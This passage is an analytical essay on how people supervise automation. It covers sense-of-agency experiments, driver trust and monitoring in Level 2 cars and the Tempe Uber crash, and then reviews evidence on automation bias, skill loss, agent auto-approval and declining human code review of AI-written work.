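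The closest evidence doesn't support the chain very well. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) analyzed data from 34 people who had to avoid a moving cloud of dots by pressing a left or right key. Depending on the block, an assistance system was worse than they were, about as good, or better. Their binding was strongest with the worst system, yet when they chose freely, they were right 78% of the time with that system and 83% with the best one.

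Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted stronger binding with the worst system, because people have to put more effort into the task when the machine is unreliable. This is plausible, but it reverses the proposed chain, in which the sense of agency produces effort. It would also mean that a strong sense of agency can be a sign of an unreliable machine.

### Explaining what the machine intends

If people feel less in control because they can't tell what a machine is about to do, explanations of its behavior might restore the feeling. Pagliari and colleagues propose that these explanations cover both the machine's immediate action and its larger goal. For example, an autopilot might show that it is about to turn left to avoid another aircraft. The researchers expect this to strengthen the operator's sense of agency and so make her more willing to accept the system.

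Vantrepotte and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Le Goff and others that supports part of this. When the system indicated what it was going to do next, people had a stronger sense of agency, performed better and found the system more acceptable. But because all three improved together, we can't tell whether feeling more in control improved performance. Knowing what the system would do next could have helped people perform better regardless of how it made them feel.

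In the dot experiment, Vantrepotte and colleagues tested a simpler kind of explanation. The system showed its confidence in each answer on half of the trials. Participants also chose freely on some trials and had to press the key the system picked on others.

Showing the system's confidence had no significant effect on binding overall. When it was shown, the interval between keypress and tone seemed 184 milliseconds too short with the worst system and 121 milliseconds too short with the best. Without it, reliability made no significant difference, and the averages imply about 134 milliseconds for both. So the confidence display seems to have strengthened binding with the worst system and, if anything, weakened it slightly with the best.

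Showing the system's confidence raised accuracy from 79% to 82% overall, but the improvement was significant only with the best system, and binding had not improved with that system. If the display had helped people by making them feel more in control, we would expect binding and accuracy to improve together. It seems more likely that people did better because they had useful advice about which answer to choose.

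Participants were also more satisfied with the system and found it more useful when it showed its confidence. They rated the best system highest on both, even though their binding was weakest with it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept a machine because it gives them a sense of agency, at least if binding measures that feeling. Vantrepotte and colleagues conclude that their measures of control and acceptability capture different things.

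When the system did not show its confidence, binding was stronger on trials where the system picked the answer than on trials where participants chose for themselves (156 versus 121 milliseconds). If stronger binding reflects a stronger feeling of control, participants felt more control over choices the system forced on them than over their own, and that feeling was badly mistaken. The other possibility is that binding is a poor measure of the feeling of control here.

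Pagliari and colleagues acknowledge that people can feel in control when they are not. They say such illusions are common when people work with machines and could help keep operators engaged, but that creating them on purpose raises ethical questions. The illusion can also be dangerous in practice, because an operator who wrongly thinks she has been in control may see no need to take over, or may take over with more confidence than her skill justifies. She may also accept blame for something she couldn't have changed. Anyone testing explanations should therefore ask operators how in control they felt and which actions were theirs and which were the machine's, then check the answers against what happened.

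## How the two obstacles combine in partly automated driving

A driver who thinks she drives better than her car's automation has good reason to monitor it. If people acted on this reasoning, human superiority bias would protect them from the dangers of passive monitoring, because those who overrated themselves most would watch most closely. Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) seems to point this way, since it found that the more operators of a simulated process plant trusted a machine, the less they monitored it.

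Drivers behave similarly. In *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, 35 people in a driving simulator did a visually demanding side task while the car drove itself. Those who trusted the automation more tended to check on it less often, and checks became less frequent as trust grew during the session. In another experiment, *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, people who trusted an automated car more watched the road less and paid more attention to a side task.

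FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the attempt by Lee, Yamani and colleagues to repeat Muir and Moray's study, *Trust in automation. Part II*, as a failure, but the dispute is about how trust grows. Muir and Moray thought that trust starts as faith in the machine and only later depends on the machine's record. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) found that people judged machines by their dependability from the start, both in the process plant and in a partly automated car. This dispute doesn't count against the link between trust and monitoring, which the driving experiments support independently.

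### Why a confident driver may not watch

Trust and human superiority bias contradict each other less than they seem to, because trust is an opinion of the machine alone, while the bias concerns how the machine compares with humans. Suppose a driver believes that her car can handle 99 out of 100 awkward situations and that she could handle all of them. She feels superior to the car but expects so little trouble from it that she sees no need to watch.

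Her confidence in herself may make watching seem even less necessary. By the earlier formula for how often an operator should check a machine, she can leave longer between checks if faults are rarer or do less harm while they go unnoticed. Someone who trusts the machine thinks faults are rare. Someone who is sure she could recover from any fault thinks an unnoticed one does little harm. If a check costs 1 unit, her beliefs lead to these intervals:

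| What she believes | Faults | Cost per unnoticed minute | Interval between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate trust, moderate self-confidence | One in 100 minutes | 10 | 4.5 minutes |
| Low trust, moderate self-confidence | One in 25 minutes | 10 | 2.2 minutes |
| Low trust, high self-confidence | One in 25 minutes | 2.5 | 4.5 minutes |
| High trust, high self-confidence | One in 400 minutes | 2.5 | 17.9 minutes |

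Drivers need to check far more often than this, but the reasoning is the same. Trust makes a person more likely to use a machine and self-confidence makes her less likely to, but both make her watch it less closely. The driver with low trust and high self-confidence feels most superior to her car, yet she watches it no more closely than the moderate driver does. If she is wrong about her ability to recover and an unnoticed fault really costs 10 a minute, she checks half as often as she should.

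The driver may also trust the machine with routine driving and herself with emergencies. She could feel superior to it and still look away on an empty highway, because she plans to step in when things get difficult. The plan fails if she gets no signal that the routine part is over.

The driver may also want to watch the road but be unable to keep it up. Vigilance research, both in general and on driving, provides a good deal of evidence for this. The gaze experiments can't distinguish between the other two explanations because they compared where people looked with their trust in the car, but not with their confidence in taking over in time. Researchers could separate the two by asking drivers what share of surprises the car would handle and what share they would handle themselves after looking away for five seconds, with separate answers for routine driving and emergencies. They could then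 raise some drivers' confidence with a few easy practice takeovers and see whether those drivers looked at the road less.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

Partly automated cars are a good place to look for both obstacles. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road constantly and deal with anything the car can't. Most of the time, she has nothing to deal with. *Underload on the Road* (2021), a review of research on drivers' vigilance, cites an analysis in which the driver of one such car had to intervene only once every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles an hour.

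Most drivers also believe they are better than average. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, argued that this belief undermines a popular standard for self-driving cars. Manufacturers often promise a car that is safer than the average human driver, but a car that meets this standard may still seem worse to these drivers than their own driving.

Suppose the average driver has 4 crashes per million miles and an automated car has 3. A driver with an average record who thinks she has only 2 will believe the car would make her less safe, when it would actually prevent a quarter of her crashes. She thinks she has 1 crash fewer than the car but actually has 1 more, so her human superiority bias is 2 crashes per million miles.

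However, most drivers could be right to think they are better than average. If nine drivers have one crash each and a tenth has eleven, the average is two, and nine of the ten are better than average. To show bias, a survey would have to compare each driver's opinion of herself with her record, and her opinion of the car with the car's record. Crashes are so rare that one driver's record is weak evidence of her skill, which also makes it hard for her to find out that she is wrong.

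Nees was concerned with whether people would accept self-driving cars. Someone who refuses to use the automation never has to monitor it, so the two obstacles can combine only in a driver who turns it on despite thinking that she drives better. Such drivers are easy to imagine, because people use these systems for comfort as well as safety.

### Too little to do behind the wheel

The dispute over whether monitoring gives people too little or too much to do extends to driving. *Underload on the Road* argues that drivers have too little to do. Because highways are monotonous and the car does most of the driving, it argues, the driver's arousal drops until she disengages.

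Drivers' own reports mostly support this. The review describes an experiment by Saxby and others in which people rated their workload significantly lower after partly automated driving than after manual driving. Neubauer and others had 184 people drive either without automation or with the option of using it. Engagement fell over the drive, and fell further when people used the automation. However, if they chose when to switch it on, those already losing interest may have been the most likely to do so. In other experiments, drivers reported more mind wandering after automated driving than manual driving.

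But the findings on workload are less uniform than the review suggests. A meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi (2025), *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describes the earlier literature as mixed.

The underload and overload accounts also overlap. One cause of failing attention described in the review is "passive fatigue", in which a person uses up her attention by forcing herself to concentrate on a task that demands little. The task is too easy, as in the underload account, but her attention fails because it is depleted, much as in the overload account.

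The design of the experiments makes it hard to tell boredom from exhaustion. Of the 20 studies in the review, 18 used simulators, and nine had only one critical event per drive. With a single event, researchers can show that people who have driven for 30 minutes react more slowly than people who have driven for 10, but they can't track one person's decline. Greenlee and others presented 15 events in 40 minutes, or one every 2 minutes and 40 seconds. That is enough to track a decline, but it makes the task much more like Mackworth's clock test than like driving on a highway where nothing goes wrong for hours.

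The review excluded studies in which people did other things while the car drove. This is sensible for studying vigilance alone, but real drivers are more likely to use their phones when the automation is on. A bored driver with a phone may never reach the state that these experiments measure, because she is already looking at her phone.

### Looking at the danger without acting

Keeping a driver's eyes on the road doesn't always prevent a crash, though it should help. Victor and colleagues tested this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) with 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. The car drove itself very reliably behind another vehicle for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation did not handle.

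Some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking straight at the obstacle.

Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had the wrong expectation. They saw the obstacle but did not understand that they had to act, presumably because the car had handled everything else for half an hour. Inattention in the usual sense can't explain their failure to act, and neither can slow reflexes alone, since they were in a position to steer or brake.

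A driver's belief that she is better than the car in an emergency can protect her only once she realizes there is an emergency. The drivers who crashed seem to have relied on the car when they should have relied on themselves. Whatever they thought of their own skill, they behaved as if they trusted the car too much.

The setting may have exaggerated the problem. People on a test track may assume that the researchers would not let them come to harm, and so wait longer to act than they would on a public road. A driver might also reasonably decide to hit a garbage bag. We also can't tell which drivers felt superior to the car. Ljung Aust (2020), in *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, compared the drivers who crashed with those who didn't by how much they trusted the car, on a scale from 1 to 7, but without a matching estimate of their own ability.

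*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found a milder version of the same problem. People responded to three hazards significantly later with Level 2 automation than when driving manually, and came closer to a collision. When driving manually, most acted before they were forced to. There was much weaker evidence that automation changed when people first looked at the hazards, and the researchers suspected that an isolated difference for one pedestrian was due to chance. So the delay seems to occur at least partly between seeing a hazard and deciding to act.

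### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The vehicle was a Volvo with an experimental driving system that Uber had designed to drive a fixed route unaided. This makes it more ambitious than the Level 2 cars on sale, but the operator had the same duty as a Level 2 driver. She had to watch the road and take over if something went wrong. The last six seconds went like this:

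| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 45 mph | Looked down towards the center console |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian but did not classify her as one | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Registered that a collision was imminent, and held back its brakes for a second | Kept looking down |
| 1 | Continued to hold back | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow gradually | Looked at the road |
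| 0.02 | Continued at 39 mph | Began to steer left |

The software had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It kept switching its classification of the woman between vehicle, bicycle and other, and discarded her earlier positions at each switch, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had also left emergencies to the operator. If the hardest braking they allowed couldn't prevent a crash, the car did not brake hard. Volvo's automatic braking would probably have done better, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was on. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

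A camera faced the operator throughout, so the evidence about her monitoring is unusually good. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the place where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

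She had put the phone in place before the drive began, and the show was already playing when she reached the public road. Her inattention that evening was therefore not the vigilance decrement seen in the laboratory, which develops over a long watch. Earlier drives may have mattered more, since she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Ignorance of the danger is an unlikely explanation, because her training had included practice with dummies that stood in for jaywalking pedestrians.

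The operator could take over when alerted. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system signaled that it was disengaging, and she had control three seconds later. The NTSB estimated that a driver had to brake about two seconds before the impact to stop in time. If she had again needed three seconds, the alert would have had to sound five seconds before the impact, barely half a second after the car first detected anything. She might have reacted faster in an emergency, but a system that alerts the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact depends entirely on her already watching the road.

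Uber had made this dependence riskier about five months earlier, when it stopped putting a second operator in each car. If two people each look away 34% of the time, independently of each other, both are looking away only about 12% of the time. The real benefit would have been smaller because the second operator also had to take notes on a laptop, but a colleague in the next seat might have discouraged the operator from watching the television show. Supervisors rarely reviewed the camera footage, but when they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the company's rule against phone use.

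The crash is much weaker evidence of what the operator believed. The NTSB attributed her distraction to automation complacency, which fits the research on people who supervise reliable machines. But it inferred this from her behavior, and her frequent short glances fit at least three explanations. She may have trusted the car to stop for pedestrians. She may have distrusted it but felt sure she could step in if she glanced every few seconds. Or she may have thought little about the car's ability or her own, and found the show more interesting than the road.

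She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the records contradict both claims. Identifying human superiority bias would require her estimates, from before the crash, of how well she and the car would each handle a hazard. The case is therefore strong evidence about passive monitoring but no evidence for or against the bias.

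It is also a reason not to treat such crashes as simply the driver's fault. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that people who assign blame should consider what a driver is able to do, since long supervision impairs her ability to take back control and she needs time to regain her awareness of the road. That defense is much stronger for the drivers on Victor and colleagues' test track, who crashed even though they kept their eyes on the road, than for an operator who chose to stream a television show.

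### Watching the driver

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars and installed a camera system that sounds an alert and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. Carmakers use similar driver monitoring systems. Some track the driver's eyes, and others check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel.

An alert of this kind might not have saved the pedestrian by itself. The operator's last look down began about six seconds before the impact. An alert set to sound after three seconds would have left her about one second to look up, understand what she saw and brake. But seven of her glances in the last three minutes had lasted at least three seconds, so the alert would already have sounded repeatedly, and her supervisor would have known. Most of the benefit would probably come from stopping the habit well before any emergency.

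Victor and colleagues' results show that monitoring drivers' eyes and hands can't correct a false expectation. *Preface to the Special Issue*, which introduces a collection of research on driver monitoring, lists two further problems that a camera pointed at the driver's eyes would miss: drivers misunderstand what their systems can do, and they lose track of which mode the car is in.

Poor monitoring systems also give drivers reasons to reject the automation. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, drivers complained of being warned to put their hands on the wheel when they were already holding it. Such false alarms are a familiar cause of disuse, and a driver who knows she is paying attention may well conclude that she can judge her attention better than the car can. Another driver said that after the car braked from 80 miles an hour to about 40 on a clear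 interstate for no apparent reason, "for the next month or so I didn't use it at all."

That driver's reaction was not necessarily biased, since unexpected braking at that speed is dangerous. But it shows how one person can face both obstacles with the same car, though perhaps at different times. She stops watching the automation after months without a fault, then stops using it after a frightening one. Lee found that trust lost after a failure can recover with further error-free experience, so the driver may later return to the automation and eventually stop watching it again.

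Victor and colleagues recommended that designers either avoid relying on the driver or make sure she knows she has to act. One way to do the second is to reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the computer takes control only when an eye tracker detects that she isn't looking at the road. She then has no machine to watch, and she keeps the practice and understanding that come from driving. She may still resent a computer that overrules her, particularly if she thinks she had everything under control, and her resentment would be justified if the system interrupted her while she was paying attention.

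## Supervising language models and AI agents

Unlike a driver, someone who supervises a language model rarely has to react within seconds. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produces text or computer code in response to written requests. Its user usually gets the finished work and can read it at her own pace. She may also supervise an AI agent, a language model that can carry out tasks by itself, for example by editing files and running programs. By the time she looks at what an agent has done, there may be hours of work to check.

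### What changes when a machine writes the work

The findings on vigilance apply least to reviewing a language model's output. In Mackworth's clock test, an observer who looked away for a second could permanently miss a signal, but a mistake in a document stays there until someone finds it. Recognizing the mistake is the hard part. In the flight simulation with four gauges, anyone who looked at a faulty gauge could see that something was wrong. A language model's mistakes come in the same fluent prose or tidy code as the rest of its output, usually with nothing to flag them, so a reviewer who doesn't know the subject well can read every word and still miss them.

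The findings on understanding apply better to language models and agents. A reviewer who starts after the work is finished has made none of the decisions in it and often can't see what the alternatives were. Bainbridge's objection also applies, because if the model writes better code than the reviewer does, it is unclear what standard she should judge it by. She is in a less difficult position than a plant operator because she can run the program on cases where she already knows the right answer, but she can't test a strategy memo this way.

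Language models are also much better at some tasks than at others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with input from over 100 experts, calls these abilities "jagged". At the time, leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but had trouble counting the objects in an image. Examples like this date quickly, but uneven ability makes it harder for people to compare themselves with the machine.

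Suppose a programmer gets 85% of her tasks right, whether they are routine or unusual. Her model gets 95% of routine tasks right but only 60% of unusual ones, and four tasks in five are routine. If she does everything herself, 85% of the work will be right. If she gives the model everything, 88% will be. If she gives it only the routine tasks, 93% will be, but to do this she has to recognize unusual tasks before she knows how they will turn out. The model is more accurate than she is overall, yet giving it every task for that reason would lower accuracy by 5 percentage points compared with giving it only the routine ones. Researchers therefore have to measure human superiority bias separately for each kind of task.

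### Accepting what the machine offers

Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI. In a randomized experiment they describe, 2,784 people annotated material with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they had a more favorable attitude towards AI.

The earlier formula for checking a machine predicts the effect of effort, since people should check less often when each check takes more work. An employer could therefore increase automation bias just by making corrections tedious, without changing anyone's opinion of the machine. The link with attitudes is harder to interpret, because people who like AI may differ from others in many ways.

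The strength and duration of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Bengio and colleagues also note that researchers have few long-term studies and little access to data on how people use these systems. The evidence shows that people sometimes accept errors they could have caught, but not how often this happens in an ordinary office.

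People also use AI for things they could easily do themselves. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave people tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist, with a chatbot just below the answer box. One group didn't do the tasks and only said they would prefer to use AI for 33% of them. Another group did the tasks and used AI for 47%. On the easier versions of the tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%.

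Yu and colleagues conclude that people don't realize how much they use AI. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because it compared one group's predictions with a different group's behavior. The first group also had no chatbot in front of them, and help may be harder to turn down when it is already on the screen.

Their second experiment is more useful here because it separates people's opinion of themselves from their opinion of the machine. Participants estimated that a task would take them 99 seconds alone and 43 with AI, but people actually took 94 and 86. They judged their own speed well but thought working with AI would be twice as fast as it was. This is the reverse of human superiority bias, at least for speed. On the easier tasks, AI slowed people down by 10 seconds, partly because they had to write or paste in a request.

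Using AI didn't correct the mistake. In a third experiment, people who had to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. This looks like the inertia in Lee and Moray's juice plant. But the tasks were trivial and the second round came straight after the first, so the effect may not last.

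### Self-confidence as a reason to check

A higher opinion of their own ability could help people who accept too much from a machine. In 2025, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues published *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a survey of knowledge workers who used generative AI at work. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking when they used it, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

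Self-confidence makes people reject good output, but it may also lead them to examine output that others would accept unchecked. Suppose a model makes a serious error in one memo in ten, each error takes 100 minutes to fix later, and checking a memo takes 5 minutes. A worker who thinks she would spot 80% of errors expects a check to save 8 minutes of later work on average, which is more than the check takes, so she does it. One who thinks she would spot only 30% expects to save 3 minutes, so she skips it.

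A confident driver may watch the road less, but she is confident that she can recover from a fault, whereas the office worker is confident that she can find one if she looks. A general question about self-confidence would mix up these two beliefs.

The survey doesn't show that raising people's confidence would make them think harder. People who know a subject well are probably both more confident and better at seeing what needs checking. If that explains the link between confidence and harder thinking, making an unskilled worker more confident wouldn't improve her checking and might lead her to reject good output. In the 2023 experiment with logic questions, people who overestimated their scores were bad at resisting wrong advice, which suggests that confidence without skill offers little protection against it.

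The survey also relied on people's reports of their own thinking, and people who work with AI judge their own performance poorly, as the overestimated scores on the law school problems showed. This weakness is common in the field. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) found 584 empirical papers on its subject. Only 21 were about AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports.

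### Learning a new library with an AI's help

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested understanding directly. In the study, 52 programmers were asked to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. All had used Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio. Half could ask a chat assistant, running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz without AI on finding errors in code, reading code and explaining Trio's main concepts.

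The group with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz and the group without it about 65%. (Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, but 4.15 points out of 27 is 15%.) According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Finding errors is the skill a person most needs to supervise a machine that writes code.

The AI group gained less of this understanding and saved little time. They took about 23 minutes and the group without AI took about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The time limit may hide some of the benefit, though, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

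According to Shen and Tamkin, people scored better without AI because they ran into errors and had to fix them. This fits the example of the leaking tank and the experiments by Kessel and Wickens, in which people learned more by controlling a system than by watching it.

The average conceals big differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

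| Pattern | What people did | People | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Growing reliance | Began with questions, then delegated | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeated debugging | Had the AI find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Generation, then questions | Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Code with explanations | Asked for both together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
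| Concepts only | Asked about ideas and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three patterns averaged 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. People in the delegation pattern and in the generation-then-questions pattern both got their code from the AI, but the latter then asked questions to check their understanding. This suggests that people can let a machine do the work and still understand it if they do something active with the result.

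The result is only suggestive, because people chose how to use the assistant. People who already understood programming well may have asked better questions, and would have done well on the quiz anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is the average of two people.

Other trials found different overall effects of AI, but in each the effect depended on how people used it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a proctored trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised their later test scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI improved people's immediate performance but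 harmed their later work without it, mainly among those who asked for solutions rather than hints.

None of these comparisons between ways of using AI was randomized. A trial that assigned some people to ask for explanations and others to ask for solutions would show whether the difference comes from the method or from the people who choose it. Agents are also worth testing separately. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from them, because users don't have to write a question for each step.

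These experiments are about learning a new skill, but Bainbridge also worried that experts would lose skills they already had. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumors without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. One study can't show that this is typical, but this one involved professionals using an existing skill.

### Approving actions and interrupting

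Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers an unusual chance to study supervision outside the laboratory. According to Anthropic, its users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, far longer than participants spent in most monitoring experiments. By default, the agent asks users to approve each action, but they can choose to approve everything automatically.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, reposted by The Greek Courier) reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions (The Decoder). This rises above 40% by the time people have had 750 sessions (Blockchain News). But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (single stretches of work), compared with 5% for new users.

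One explanation for the increase in interruptions is that experienced users supervise differently. They watch the work and step in when they see a problem, rather than checking every step in advance. In the terms of Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, they move from agreeing to each decision to being able to veto it. If they were only becoming complacent, we would expect them to interrupt less as they approved more.

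The higher rate of interruptions doesn't necessarily mean closer supervision, however. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she has less need to interrupt. Once she approves everything automatically, interrupting is her main way to stop the agent. Experienced users also give the agent more ambitious tasks, with more that can go wrong. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

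The increase in automatic approval is equally hard to interpret. Anthropic suggests that people gradually come to trust the agent, but also that some set it up the way they prefer once they know it. Manual approval may not protect someone much anyway if she presses the button hundreds of times a day and has stopped reading what she approves.

The longest turns are the most like passive monitoring. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, the typical turn lasts 45 seconds, which leaves little time for attention to drift. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes when they could do something else and read the result afterwards. That may be sensible, but it leaves all the supervision to the final review.

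These data can't show how many of the agent's errors users missed. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills" as a way for organizations to monitor overreliance. A drill that put known errors into an agent's work could show whether people who approve everything automatically catch fewer of them than people who approve each step.

### Reviewing twice as much code

In software companies, the final check is usually code review. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

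The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI accounted for only part of this increase: when He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and allowed for changes that affected everyone, their main estimate of its effect was 1.46 times. By the end of the period, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

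The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level because the company also had more active developers. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
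| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

People did more reviewing overall, even though the share of pull requests they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written comment from a person therefore rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, as before, and approved about twice as many without comment.

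The reviewers had too much to do, like the people who missed gauge faults in the flight simulation. People with a fixed amount of time for careful review would produce these figures even if they distrusted every line, so we need not assume that the reviewers had come to trust the AI.

Any harm is hard to see so far. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes after adopting AI, and they weren't significantly more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and don't show how easy the code will be to maintain. Someone repairing the code in two years may find that nobody at the company ever understood it.

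Automated reviewers may also have caught many of the errors people used to catch, which would hide any loss of human attention until the automation failed. They give less protection if they tend to make the same mistakes as the system that wrote the code.

The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so it may not be typical, but review is also light in open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents for popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments. However, maintainers can read a change without commenting, so a person will have read some of the 61%.

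*On Autopilot?* (2026) studied pull requests that people wrote with AI. Of those that were merged, 79% had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who did not own the code got their work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the opposite of the pattern for work by people alone. This is worrying if it holds up, because we would expect newcomers to get more scrutiny, but their changes may have been smaller or safer.

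It isn't clear that AI itself is the reason for lighter review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organizations that develop AI. Pull requests with traces of AI typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower than the others. But the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that most of the gap came from a few very productive people whose work gets little review. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of pull requests, including those without traces of AI. If AI has weakened review, it may have done so mainly by adding to everyone's workload.

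### When people are right to prefer themselves

Rejecting an AI's work can also be good judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents work on two research questions that human researchers had already studied. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results.

A researcher who concluded from this that she was a better scientist than the agents could well be right, and if so, she would not be showing human superiority bias. But she would be wrong to extend that conclusion to engineering, which the agents managed without her. As with the programmer's routine and unusual tasks, a single answer to "who is better?" can mislead because the answer depends on the task.

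There are only two cases, and the original authors are unusual judges. They know the questions better than anyone else but also have a personal stake in them, as did the self-reliant operators in Beck and colleagues' competition experiment. If independent experts judged the agents' papers and the authors' papers without knowing which was which, we could tell how much of the rejection was due to the quality of the work.

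By contrast, the tutors who judged praise with an AI's help resisted its correct verdicts even though they were no more accurate than untrained people. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring how good the person and the machine are at that particular task.

Those measurements also go out of date. Suppose a programmer correctly believes that she gets 80% of a certain kind of task right and her model gets 70%. If a new version gets 90% right and she still believes it gets 70%, her bias rises from 0 to 20 points, even though her opinion of herself hasn't changed. When models improve this quickly, someone could become biased just by not trying the new version.

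### Letting the AI call on people

Combinations of people and AI have mostly done worse than the better of the two alone. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the usual division of work, in which people plan the task, decide when to use the AI and check its output, even when the AI is better at all of this. In their system, the AI instead runs the task and calls on a person when it needs something from them, as it might call on a calculator or a search engine.

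Before starting, each user fills in a questionnaire about her skills, knowledge and preferences, and about which decisions need her approval. The AI divides the task into steps and asks for her help when a step needs human judgment or creativity, when she has information that the AI lacks, or when she has to authorize or take responsibility for something.

Tang and colleagues tested the design on 32 people. Half planned trips within a budget and half wrote story outlines. Each person did one task with this system and a similar task with an ordinary chat assistant. Both systems ran on GPT-4o, and participants had the same time limit with each.

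| Measure | Ordinary assistant | AI in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of travel plans | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| Quality of stories, as scored by a language model | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| Share of comparisons won, as judged by 20 people (stories) | 37% | 61% |
| Mental effort in writing stories | 87.9 | 70.6 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. People also seemed to find trip planning less effortful when the AI was in charge, but that difference could have been due to chance.

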